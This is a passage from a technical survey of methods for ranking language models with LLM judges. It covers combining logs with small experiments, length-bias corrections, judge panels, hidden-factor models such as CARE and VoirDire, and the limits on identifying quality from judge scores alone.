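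Grounded adapts the method of Kallus and colleagues, who fit a model to a large observational dataset and then use a small experiment to learn how the model's predictions are biased. They assume the bias has a simpler form than the effect they want to estimate, so they need less data to learn it. They tested this on data from a large school experiment with small classes and teachers' aides.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the best possible correction of a chosen form can't increase the average squared error. An estimated correction can. If the log's bias is b, the estimated correction is h and the evaluator subtracts a share t of it, the squared error changes by

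t²h² − 2tbh

Suppose that a summary's score in the log is 0.05 too high and a small experiment gives an estimated correction of 0.12. Subtracting the full correction leaves an error of −0.07, which is worse than the original error, but subtracting half leaves only −0.01. The method therefore uses the experiment to choose how much of the correction to apply.

CVCI stands for cross-validated causal inference and comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. The regression minimises

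(1 − λ) × (mean squared error on the experiment) + λ × (mean squared error on the log)

plus the ridge penalty. With λ = 0 it uses only the experiment, and with λ = 1 only the log. To choose λ, the evaluator repeatedly sets aside part of the experiment and checks which value predicts it best. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with data on a job-training programme. People without the training averaged 4,600 dollars in the experiment but 21,600 in a larger observational sample, and the method gave the observational sample almost no weight. After they adjusted for background characteristics, the average weight was 0.77.

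Jin and Syrgkanis choose λ by holding out whole models and testing how well the method predicts those models' averages. This is a suitable test because a ranking depends on errors that differ between models. But their smallest experiments have only 20 ratings for 20 summarisation systems. With random assignment, about seven systems would get no rating, and the choice of λ would depend on very little evidence.

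### Choosing a system for each article

The summarisation benchmark uses 48 fairly difficult news articles from CNN/DailyMail and 20 systems. Sixteen of the systems use one of two Gemma 3 models with different prompts, and the other four are extractive (they select sentences from the article). The researchers stored 960 summaries, one for each article and system, along with the judge's four sub-scores and its count of unsupported claims for each summary. They describe the proxy features as a "heuristic auxiliary-feature channel" derived from the stored outputs and judge metadata. Their protocol doesn't list the individual features, so it is hard to tell which kinds of record helped or were missing.

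The researchers defined four types of simulated user who weight the four criteria differently, and calculated each type's rating as a weighted sum of the judge's scores. The smooth reward is the average of these four ratings.

The sharpened reward raises the weights to the 16th power and rescales them, subtracts a penalty for unsupported claims, and applies the steep logistic curve discussed earlier. Starting weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the most important criterion 99 per cent of the total weight. A score of 5 out of 5 on that criterion would then produce a rating near 1, and a 4 would produce a rating near 0. For users with such weights, the sharpened reward mostly measures whether their most important criterion scored 5.

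The researchers also simulated the logs. A program drew an article and a type of user, then chose a system with a probability that depended on the article and, to a varying degree, on the type of user. The researchers combined six strengths of self-selection, logs of 2,000 or 20,000 records, experiments of 20 or 200 ratings, and both rewards into 48 settings, and repeated each one 30 times. Each time they trained the methods on about 38 articles and tested them on the other 10.

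For each test article, each method recommended the system with the highest predicted reward. Regret is the reward of the best stored summary minus the reward of the recommended system's summary, averaged over articles. The table below shows excess regret, which is the average difference between a method's regret and the lowest regret in the same setting.

| Method | Excess regret | Average rank | Settings in the top three |
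| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVCI | 4.8% | 2.04 | 43 of 48 |
| Log-only | 7.9% | 2.83 | 32 |
| Experiment-only | 8.8% | 2.90 | 32 |
| Grounded | 7.9% | 3.21 | 26 |
| CVCI-Residual | 24.0% | 4.40 | 9 |
| Proxy | 77.6% | 5.62 | 2 |

The regrets for the smooth reward show where the proxy method lost most.

| Method | 20 ratings, 2,000 log records | 20 ratings, 20,000 log records | 200 ratings, 2,000 log records | 200 ratings, 20,000 log records |
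| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVCI | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 |
| Log-only | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment-only | 0.0170 | 0.0140 | 0.0121 | 0.0118 |
| Grounded | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Proxy | 0.0330 | 0.0365 | 0.0184 | 0.0124 |

With 20 ratings, the proxy method had about two to three times the regret of the experiment-only method, even though a small set of features should help most when ratings are scarce. With 200 ratings and the longer log, it came within about 5 per cent of the best method.

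The likely reason is that the features held too little information. A linear fit on them explained only 16.1 per cent of the variance in the smooth reward on new articles. The proxy method may also have done worse because Jin and Syrgkanis left it at its default settings, while they tuned Grounded and both forms of CVCI on the experiment. Despite the 77.6 per cent figure, the absolute differences are small, and the largest gap in the table, between 0.0365 and 0.0120, is about 0.12 points on the judge's five-point scale.

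The order of the better methods is uncertain. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log's ratings, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 with the short log and 0.0140 with the long one. That difference of 0.0030 is probably noise, and it is larger than CVCI's lead of 0.0020 with the long log. Jin and Syrgkanis also ran a second comparison with the smooth reward that included the same budget, 20,000 log records and 20 ratings. There, the experiment-only method won at four of the six strengths of self-selection, Grounded won at two, and CVCI won at none. The proxy method didn't win anywhere in that comparison or in a separate test with artificial rewards, so its weak result is more consistent than the order of the better methods.

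Self-selection seems to have done little harm in this benchmark. CVCI had almost the same regret as the log-only method in every column, which suggests that it usually gave the log nearly all the weight. The four types of user combine the same four scores, so they may rate a given summary similarly. A log-only regression also removes part of the bias by comparing texts. A real log could have much stronger confounding. The longer log may have helped so little because all 20,000 simulated records came from about 760 training summaries, whereas a real log would also contain new texts as it grew.

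Under the sharpened reward, average regret rose from 0.0267 to 0.0773 for the proxy method and from 0.0126 to 0.0423 for CVCI. It rose less for the experiment-only method, from 0.0147 to 0.0376, which left that method with lower regret than CVCI. Some of this rise comes from the curve itself, which increases the regret from each mistake. The proxies explained slightly more of the variance than before (0.171).

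### Estimating averages for the ranking

For a leaderboard, an evaluator needs each model's average reward, not a recommendation for each article. Jin and Syrgkanis estimated these averages in two ways. The direct method averages the predicted rewards of a model's stored outputs. The doubly robust method adds a correction to that average, based on how far the experiment's actual ratings of the model's outputs were above or below the predictions. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error in a model's average, with 20,000 log records and 100, 200 or 800 ratings.

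| Method | Direct | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy | 0.0201 | 0.0560 |
| Log-only | 0.0479 | 0.0393 |
| CVCI | 0.0479 | 0.0540 |
| Experiment-only | 0.0835 | 0.1607 |

The proxy method had by far the smallest direct error, though its features explained little of the variance. Both can be true because features might indicate which systems are generally good but not which articles each one handles best. An example with two articles and two systems shows the difference.

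| | Article 1, A | Article 1, B | Article 2, A | Article 2, B | Average of A | Average of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Predictor P | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Predictor Q | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Predictor P predicts both averages exactly, but it recommends B for every article and loses 0.20 on article 1, for an average regret of 0.10. Predictor Q's predictions are all 0.10 too low, yet it recommends the better model for each article. Poor choices for single articles therefore don't imply poor estimates of model averages, or vice versa.

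The benchmark's results are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because the researchers measured regret and the error in averages with different numbers of ratings. Much of the proxy method's excess regret came from experiments with 20 ratings, where they didn't measure the error in averages. With 200 ratings and the longer log, the proxy method did well on both measures. Its regret was 0.0124 under the smooth reward, and its error in the averages was 0.0187.

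A small error in the averages can also produce a wrong ranking. A large error may do little harm to the ranking when much of it shifts every system equally. Predictor Q's error is such a shift, and part of the experiment-only method's error may be too.

The doubly robust correction made the proxy method worse because the correction was noisy. With 100 ratings spread over 20 systems, each correction relies on about five ratings, and its standard error is about 0.45 times the typical prediction error for a single summary. With 800 ratings, the factor falls to 0.16. Even then, the correction raised the proxy method's error from 0.0190 to 0.0298. It lowered the error of the log-only method, which had more bias to remove, from 0.0479 to 0.0310. In a simulation with strong self-selection, a deliberately crude prediction model and 3,200 ratings, the correction reduced the error from 0.0663 to 0.0154.

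Grounded's results also depended on the measure. In the second comparison, it came first in all 24 settings on both of the study's ranking metrics, top-1 and top-3, but had the lowest regret in only 6. Jin and Syrgkanis explain that a few large mistakes drive regret, and average ranking metrics don't pick these out. For example, a method that finds the best summary for nine articles out of ten but loses 0.30 on the tenth would have a regret of 0.03. A method that finds the best summary for only five but loses just 0.02 on each of the others would have a regret of 0.01. The second method would serve readers better, even though it finds the best summary less often.

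None of these measures tests the judge, because the target reward is calculated from the judge's own scores. A method with zero regret could still recommend summaries that expert readers dislike.

Another limit is that the benchmark stores only one summary per article and system. The theorem concerns a model's average reward over all the texts it might write, but the benchmark treats the reward of one text as that average. Some systems may rank as "best" for an article only because their stored summary happened to score well. Repeating the sampling 30 times doesn't help, because every repetition uses the same 960 summaries.

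### When the reward depends on whether the code works

Jin and Syrgkanis's second benchmark uses code, where tests can check part of the reward. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that people have checked, and its patches from a public collection. For each issue and coding agent there is one stored patch, with one score for whether it fixes the issue and three for its size, how localised its changes are and how well it sticks to the issue. The reward for a type of user is

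w × α × (fix success) + (1 − w) × (patch quality)

where w is that user's weight on fix success, α is a multiplier from 0 to 1 that the researchers varied, and patch quality combines the other three scores. Again they simulated the choices of users. They kept the log at 2,000 records and the experiment at 100 ratings, and repeated each setting 10 times.

Here the proxy features come from statistics about the patches. The table compares the proxy method's regret with the regret of the better of the log-only and CVCI methods, when each patch's quality is a weighted average of its three scores. A negative number means that the proxy method did better.

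| Multiplier α on fix success | Difference in regret |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.0039 |
| 0.25 | +0.0003 |
| 1 | +0.0415 |

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of variance that the proxies explained fell from 0.347 to 0.081, while the share that fix success alone explained rose from almost zero to 0.967. The two shares were equal near α = 0.25. The patches and their four scores stayed the same throughout, so the proxies became less useful only because the definition of a good patch changed.

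The crossing at 0.25 could fall elsewhere with different patches or users. The value also doesn't mean that fix success makes up a quarter of the reward. At 0.25, for a user with w = 0.4, a working patch adds only 0.1 to the reward, while patch quality can add up to 0.6. Fix success can still account for most of the differences in reward between patches, because it separates them sharply while their quality scores may be close together.

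The proxy method's best result also came from a favourable case, α = 0, where the reward ignores whether the patch works and depends only on properties such as size, which patch statistics should capture well. Even there the gain was only 0.0039, slightly above the 0.003 threshold that Jin and Syrgkanis use for treating a difference in this benchmark as substantive. When fix success had its full weight, the loss was more than ten times as large as that gain. Someone unsure how closely the reward follows the proxies would therefore risk losing much more by using the method than they could gain.

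The researchers also varied how the three quality scores combine, moving from a weighted average to a weakest-link rule that counts only the lowest score. This mainly affected Grounded. At α = 0, its regret exceeded the log-only method's by 0.0495 under the average and by 0.0126 under the weakest-link rule. In 20 of the 25 combinations of reward settings, the gap between the two best methods was below 0.0015, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

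Fix success is more objective than a judge's score, but it is still a proxy for correct code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed the validation tests of SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn. Some of these patches failed when run against all of the developers' tests, which lowered the rate of solved issues by 4.5 percentage points on average. If some agents are more likely than others to write patches that pass the validation tests without solving the issue, fix success will also have a model-specific bias.

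Jin and Syrgkanis recommend that evaluators check on new tasks whether proxy features predict the intended reward better than a simple measure such as fix success before relying on them. They also recommend testing whether additional experimental ratings noticeably improve the results. Both tests need ratings that the proxies did not help to produce. Jin and Syrgkanis still advise a live randomised trial before anyone uses the estimates to choose a model for deployment.

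## Correcting judge bias without trusted labels

Expert ratings are expensive, so evaluators often try to remove bias using only judges' scores and verdicts. Some estimate how much a judge rewards a presentation feature, such as length, and subtract that amount. Others combine several judges and hope that their errors cancel. Either approach can improve or worsen a ranking, depending on assumptions about quality that evaluators can't test with judge scores.

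### Subtracting the effect of length

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's, and models could raise their win rates by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences, with the difference in length as one term, and reporting the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

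Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined what this kind of adjustment can achieve. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to single answers instead of whole models, and add a term for a presentation feature and a term for position. If the judge sees answer a first and answer b second, then

probability that the judge picks a = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

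where σ is the logistic function, as before. Each answer has a quality θ and a feature x, for example 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The number c is the bonus that the judge gives for elaboration, and κ is its preference for the first answer. An evaluator fits all of these to the judge's verdicts and then ranks the answers by θ, on the theory that c has absorbed the bias.

The theory fails because the verdicts can't separate θ from c. Take any number δ, raise the quality of every elaborate answer by δ, and lower the bonus by the same amount:

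θ′_i = θ_i + δx_i and c′ = c − δ

θ′_a − θ′_b + c′(x_a − x_b) = θ_a − θ_b + δ(x_a − x_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b)

= θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b)

Every predicted probability is the same as before, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two versions. The verdicts identify only an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx. Suppose this is 1.0 for a terse summary and 1.3 for an elaborate one. If the bonus for elaboration is zero, the elaborate summary is better by 0.3, but if the bonus is 0.5, the terse one is better by 0.2. An evaluator can detect position bias, by contrast, by showing the judge the same pair in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

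Xu and colleagues note that specialists in psychological measurement have long known this result. They also checked it on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they moved c up or down by as much as 1 and refitted everything else, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

### What the prior assumes

Software still returns a single value for c, because the fit includes a prior. A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, and here it works as a penalty on large numbers. The estimated bonus is

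ĉ = λN × Cov(φ, x) / (λN × Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where φ is apparent quality, N is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² are the strengths of the penalties on quality and on the bonus. In the main experiments N was 30, half of the answers were elaborate, λ was 1 and 1/τ² was 0.1. With those numbers, the formula attributes about 99 per cent of the average difference in apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers to bias. In effect, the evaluator has assumed that elaborate answers are no better on average.

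Without a correction, the judge overrates elaborate answers by the true bonus, while the corrected estimate underrates them by roughly their real advantage in quality. The correction therefore makes the comparison between the two groups more accurate only if the real advantage is smaller than the bonus. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction likewise helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and eventually it did harm. This turning point came at a correlation of 0.22 when the true bonus was 0.5, and at 0.60 when the bonus was 3. It also changed with the number of answers, so it can't serve as a general threshold.

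The proof applies when each answer has its own quality, but a leaderboard needs only one number per model. If the regression assigns each model a single quality, the variation in length among a model's own answers does identify a length coefficient. But the coefficient measures bias only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which is a version of the assumption made earlier in the prior. If the longer answers are better, the regression counts the real benefit as part of the judge's bonus for length, and a model that writes more loses credit for detail that readers wanted.

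### Fifteen judges and a known answer

To measure the effect on real judges, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers of known quality to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer contained six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In half of the answers, they added an empty but authoritative-sounding clause to every statement. Five answers in each set had no false statements, and the task was to find those five from the judge's verdicts on every pair of answers, presented in both orders. The table shows the share of the five that each method found.

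| Judge | Sets of answers | Without correction | With correction | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
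| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The other seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five answers with or without the correction, but each judged only one to three sets. The correction also could not improve on a perfect result, so these judges could still have a small bias that would matter among answers closer in quality.

The samples are small for some of the cheap judges too. With n sets, the exact test used by Xu and colleagues can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.06 for five sets and 0.25 for three. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, with ten sets each, were statistically significant. Llama's gain appeared again with statements about Python programming, where the share rose from 0.46 to 0.72.

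The more important limit is that the experiment made the assumption true. Xu and colleagues assigned the extra clauses almost independently of quality, so subtracting everything associated with elaboration removed very little real quality. Under these conditions, simply regressing the uncorrected scores on length and keeping the residuals found 85% of the best answers for the five most biased judges, just as many as the full model. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, the correction lowered the share of best answers found from 86% to 79%, because it estimated a bonus that should have been zero.

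### Why the same correction helps on LLMBar and hurts on SummEval

LLMBar includes adversarial subsets in which the worse answer looks attractive. In one of them, Neighbor, the longer answer is better only 13 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that combined the judge's score with differences in length and formatting. This raised agreement with the correct answers from 0.58 to 0.86 on Neighbor and from 0.63 to 0.80 on another adversarial subset. On the Natural subset, where the judge chose the longer answer about as often as it was better, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

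This regression learned from the correct answers, which an evaluator without trusted labels doesn't have. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would match its 0.86 without a judge, because the shorter answer is right about 87 per cent of the time on this subset. The result shows that the judge's preference for length was a mistake on these pairs, but not how to discover that from the judge's verdicts.

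On SummEval, human experts tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Xu and colleagues applied the correction there without labels, using word count as the feature. Across 20 articles, the share of the best summaries found was 0.52 before the correction and 0.43 after it. The share also fell on Nectar, a collection with seven answers per prompt, from 0.58 to 0.52. Nectar is weaker evidence because its reference rankings come from GPT-4, which may reward detail for its own sake, so a correction that moves results away from those rankings could move them closer to what people want.

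If one summarisation model writes longer summaries because it covers more of each article, a length correction made without trusted labels will reduce its lead whether or not readers value the extra coverage. The corrected and uncorrected leaderboards could rank different models first, and the judge's verdicts would be consistent with both rankings.

### Two versions of the same text

An evaluator who can edit the texts has a way out. Xu and colleagues took the same statements in a terse and an elaborate version and had the judge compare the two. Both versions have the same quality, so θ cancels and only the bonus and the position term remain. If the judge picks the elaborate version 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 70 per cent when it comes second, then

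c + κ = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

c − κ = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

which gives a bonus of about 1.52 and a position preference of about 0.67. With such pairs in the data, the evaluator can also estimate the quality of every text, since the two versions share one θ.

Linking the versions provided much more information about c. Xu and colleagues measured how much worse the fit became, in nats (a logarithmic unit), when they moved c away from its best value. Without the link, the fit did not change at any sample size. With it, the fit worsened by 10.8 nats for 8 texts in two versions and by 172.7 nats for 40. These experiments tested whether c could be estimated, but not whether the corrected rankings were more accurate.

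This correction works only if the edit doesn't change the summary's quality. That was a safe assumption when the edit added empty clauses, but it is less safe with real summaries, where a longer version usually contains more information. The measured bonus also applies only to the kind of elaboration the edit added. If a model writes long summaries because it adds examples, a bonus estimated from pompous filler may be the wrong amount to subtract.

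### A few labels to decide whether to correct

The other remedy from Xu and colleagues, which they call a trusted-anchor gate, uses a small number of labels. The evaluator gets trusted verdicts on some pairs from people or a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one. The evaluator uses the labels only to decide whether subtracting the bias does more good than harm, not to estimate the bias.

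Xu and colleagues tested the gate on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted pairs 100 times for each. Where length was a legitimate sign of quality, the gate wrongly turned on the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions with five trusted pairs, and in none with ten or more. Because the 6,000 decisions come from only 60 independent sets, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 6 per cent.

The gate was much less successful at switching the correction on when it would help, doing so in 22 per cent of cases with five pairs and 59 per cent with forty. With forty pairs, the gated method found 76 per cent of the best answers, compared with 85 per cent if the correction had always been on. At July 2026 prices, forty verdicts from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons. Letting GPT-5.1 judge everything cost about $0.28 and required no correction.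 The cheap judge therefore clearly saves money only if the evaluator can reuse one gate decision on many similar sets. If the strong judge shares the cheap judge's bias towards elaboration, the gate will approve the wrong ranking.

### Averaging a panel of judges

Panels avoid having to name the bias in advance. A preference for long summaries in one judge might offset a preference for short ones in another, and the evaluator doesn't have to measure either. But the average removes only errors that differ from judge to judge. Let each judge's error in the gap between models A and B have a standard deviation of 0.10, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. For a panel of p judges, the standard deviation of the average error is

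0.10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/p)

| Judges in the panel | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.071 |

If A is truly better by 0.04 and the errors follow a normal distribution, a panel of twenty independent judges would put B first about 4 per cent of the time. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would put B first about 29 per cent of the time.

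Own-family preference is one error that pushes judges in different directions, since each favours a different model. An evaluator can drop a model's judgements of its own outputs, as Liu and colleagues did when their five candidate models also served as the judges.

This rule can bias the comparison when the judges differ in strictness. Model A's scores come from judges B, C, D and E, and model B's from A, C, D and E. If judge B scores everything 0.4 lower than judge A, model A loses 0.1 relative to model B. The win rates that Liu and colleagues calculated avoid this problem because they come from rankings, which don't depend on how strict a judge is overall. But a little self-preference can still affect them. If judge A moves its own summary from third place to first, the two summaries it overtakes each drop a place, and those lower places still count. Using only the judges that wrote neither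 summary in a pair avoids both problems, but leaves only three of the five judges for each pair.

Dropping self-judgements doesn't remove a preference that all five models share, such as one for machine-written prose in general. Liu and colleagues could check for this separately because crowd workers ranked the same kinds of summaries. Human summaries won 66 to 90 per cent of the crowd workers' comparisons, close to the 70 to 95 per cent they won with the model judges, so a shared preference for machine text evidently didn't decide the comparison between human and machine summaries. The check is less informative about the order of the five models, which varied between datasets.

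### Pulling judges towards their consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make individual judges behave more like the panel. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings. In Elo, a rating system from chess, the winner's rating rises after each comparison by K(1 − p), where p is the winner's chance of winning implied by the old ratings and K is a constant, here 32.

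UDA replaces the fixed step and the plain win or loss with values from a small neural network. The network's inputs are numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Including the judge's own answer lets the network detect when the judge may be favouring an answer that resembles its own. Zhang and colleagues trained the network without human labels to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges' original ratings. They then tested it on 100 new prompts with human judgements.

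| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Correlation with human judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ratings from single judges | 194 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Average of the ten judges' original ratings | none | 0.89 |

Single judges improved a lot, but the plain average beat them without any training. UDA would therefore be most useful to someone who can use ten judges once to train the network, but only one afterwards. All the correlations are computed from ten models, so they are imprecise.

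In the third row, where UDA had no information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another more than under full UDA but agreed with people less than at the starting point. An evaluator who had no human judgements and chose the version with the smallest spread between judges would have picked this one.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that alignment reduces bias, but it concerns the judges one at a time. In their simplified model, judge k's error changes from ε_k to

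αε_k + (1 − α)ε̄

where ε̄ is the average error of the panel and α is between 0 and 1. The typical size of the errors can't increase. If one takes the average of the new errors over all judges, however, the result is ε̄ again. In this model, then, alignment doesn't change the panel's own ranking at all, and it leaves any error that the judges share exactly where it was. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges have the same bias, the method may reinforce it.

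### Looking for shared hidden factors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the shared error from quality. It assumes that several hidden factors affect the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length, that affect many judges at once. Some judges may also be linked directly, for example because they come from the same company.

For numerical scores, the method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly two judges' scores move together once all the other judges are taken into account. It splits this matrix into two parts:

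Θ = S − L

S represents the direct links between judges, most of which are zero. L has low rank, so a small number of factors can generate it. The eigenvectors of L show how strongly each judge responds to each factor. This recovers the factors if they differ in strength and the judges' patterns of response to them are orthogonal, which roughly means that the patterns don't overlap.

The factors are unlabeled, so Zhao and colleagues assume that the strongest one is quality and weight the judges by their response to it. This seems reasonable when a dataset ranges from terrible answers to excellent ones, but it is much less safe when the models are close in quality. In a set of summaries from strong and weak models, for example, quality might account for a variance of 1.0 in the scores and length for 0.3. If the set is limited to the best five models, whose summaries are similar in quality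 but very different in length, quality might fall to 0.2 while length stays at 0.3. The method would then rank the models by length, because it is now the strongest factor. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor, or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly.

The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 open models as judges, none with more than 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings. The largest reported improvement was 26.8 per cent over majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. Simply averaging the judges' ratings gave an error of 0.686 on that dataset, so CARE's improvement over averaging was 9 per cent.

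A second version, for preferences and yes-or-no verdicts, divides the judges into three groups and uses patterns across all three at once. On human preferences between summaries it was right 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the first version and 60.0 per cent for majority voting. On toxic comments the first version did better, with 77.8 per cent against 74.9. On one set of Reddit answers, the first version did much worse than majority voting, with 54.3 per cent against 62.6. Someone without labels would have little basis for choosing between the versions.

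### Why agreement can't identify quality

Two years of panel methods (majority votes, weighted averages, hidden-factor models) all look for quality in what the judges have in common.

 Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that the scores alone can't show which common influence is the quality. Two judges are enough to see why:

score from judge 1 = q + c

score from judge 2 = q − c

Suppose q and c are independent and equally variable. The average of the two judges' scores is exactly q, and c appears only in their disagreement. Averaging therefore recovers quality if q is quality and c is length, but it recovers length if the two are swapped. The scores have the same distribution either way, so we can't tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited data. When one influence is stronger than the other, a method such as CARE may be able to separate them, but someone still has to decide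 which one to call quality.

Like Xu and colleagues, Shin and Sala get the missing information by editing texts. They change the formatting, wording, length or order of some outputs while trying to preserve quality, and have the same judges score both versions. If Δ is the list of changes in the judges' scores for one text, the average of ΔΔᵀ over all the edited texts forms a matrix G that records which judges react to such edits and which react together. The method can first shrink the scores along the most sensitive directions. It then chooses weights w for the judges that make

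variance of the weighted score across outputs / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²)

as large as possible. The numerator favours weights that distinguish between outputs, and wᵀGw penalises weights that respond to superficial edits. The last term, in which ρ is a constant, keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If added bullet points raise one judge's score by 1.0 and another's by 0.1, the second judge will usually get more weight.

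The table shows the average error on two sets of human ratings of summaries, with 11 small open models as judges.

| Method | SummEval coherence (scale 1–5) | Summaries of Reddit posts (scale 1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 0.819 | 1.434 |
| Average | 0.753 | 1.453 |
| CARE | 0.729 | 1.392 |
| VoirDire | 0.701 | 1.346 |

VoirDire beat the best alternative on eleven of the study's twelve datasets. This comparison measures errors on single outputs, though, and some of these errors may cancel in a ranking. A more direct test of bias added decoration, such as emojis and bold type, to answers. The decoration moved the judges' average score by 0.506 points on a ten-point scale and VoirDire's score by 0.304.

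Creating the edited pairs requires no labels, but Shin and Sala used human ratings of 10 to 15 per cent of each dataset to choose among dozens of candidate edits and to set the method's parameters. For SummEval, they kept 4 of 24 kinds of edit. The published results don't show how well the method would work if an evaluator had to make these choices without labels.

No set of weights can remove the length bias if every judge responds to quality and length in the same proportion. Each score is then some multiple of q + c, and so is every weighted sum of the scores. The panel helps only if some judges are less susceptible to length than others. When none are, the evaluator can still use the edited pairs to measure the effect of length and subtract it from each output's score, as in the paired design for a single judge.

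### When scores identify a ranking

The corrections so far have relied on assumptions about quality or on edited texts. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *LLMs Judging LLMs*, uses geometry to explain why a judge that makes the same errors for every model can rank the models with two score levels but not always with three.

When a judge gives only pass or fail, each model can be placed on a line by its pass rate. Models fall between two endpoints: the pass rate of a model with only bad outputs and the pass rate of a model with only good outputs. Without labels, these endpoints are unknown. But a model with more good outputs is always closer to the good endpoint, so the order along the line is the true order.

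With three levels, each model is a point in a triangle, and the judge's average treatment of bad, decent and excellent outputs gives three corners around the models. Many different sets of corners fit the same points, and they can imply different rankings. Consider these judge scores for two models:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.2 |
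| Model B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |

If the judge makes no errors, A is better. If instead the judge gives a 3 to half of all bad summaries, whichever model wrote them, and scores everything else correctly, then 60 per cent of A's summaries are bad, 20 per cent are decent and 20 per cent are excellent, for a true mean of 1.6. B's shares are 40, 50 and 10 per cent, for a true mean of 1.7, so B is better. Both cases produce exactly the scores in the table. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding more judges doesn't remove this ambiguity in general, although a large enough difference between two models can settle their order.

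The two-level result also gives some support for excluding self-judgements. If judges make equal errors for every model except their own, the ranking is still identified with at least two judges and four candidates, as long as each judge does better than chance. Vossler and colleagues went further in their experiments and excluded judgements of models from the judge's own family. This raised the correlation between the estimated and true rankings from 0.760 to 0.818 on GPQA but lowered it from 0.846 to 0.822 on MMLU Pro, perhaps because dropping judgements also discards useful data.

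Asking for pass-or-fail verdicts doesn't always correct judge bias. It changes the target from average quality to the share of outputs that pass, and the error rate of a length-biased judge still depends on length. If the judge passes 50 per cent of bad summaries when they are long and 20 per cent when they are short, a wordy model can rank above a better one that writes shorter summaries.

Vossler and colleagues therefore treat the judge's error rates as uncertain and put a prior on them. They check how the ranking changes under other priors, and can allow the error rates to vary between models. On a set of Reddit summaries with human ratings, this hardly changed the order. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.885 for a plain average of the judges and 0.885 or 0.907 for the new method, depending on whether errors could vary. The intervals improved more. Ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap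 intervals contained a model's true rank 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the new ones. On the olympiad problems, coverage was 56 per cent when the method assumed equal errors across models, and it reached 90 per cent only when the method allowed the judge's errors to differ greatly between models. This widens the intervals, so the order of more pairs of models remains undecided.

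## Correcting judge bias with a small set of trusted labels

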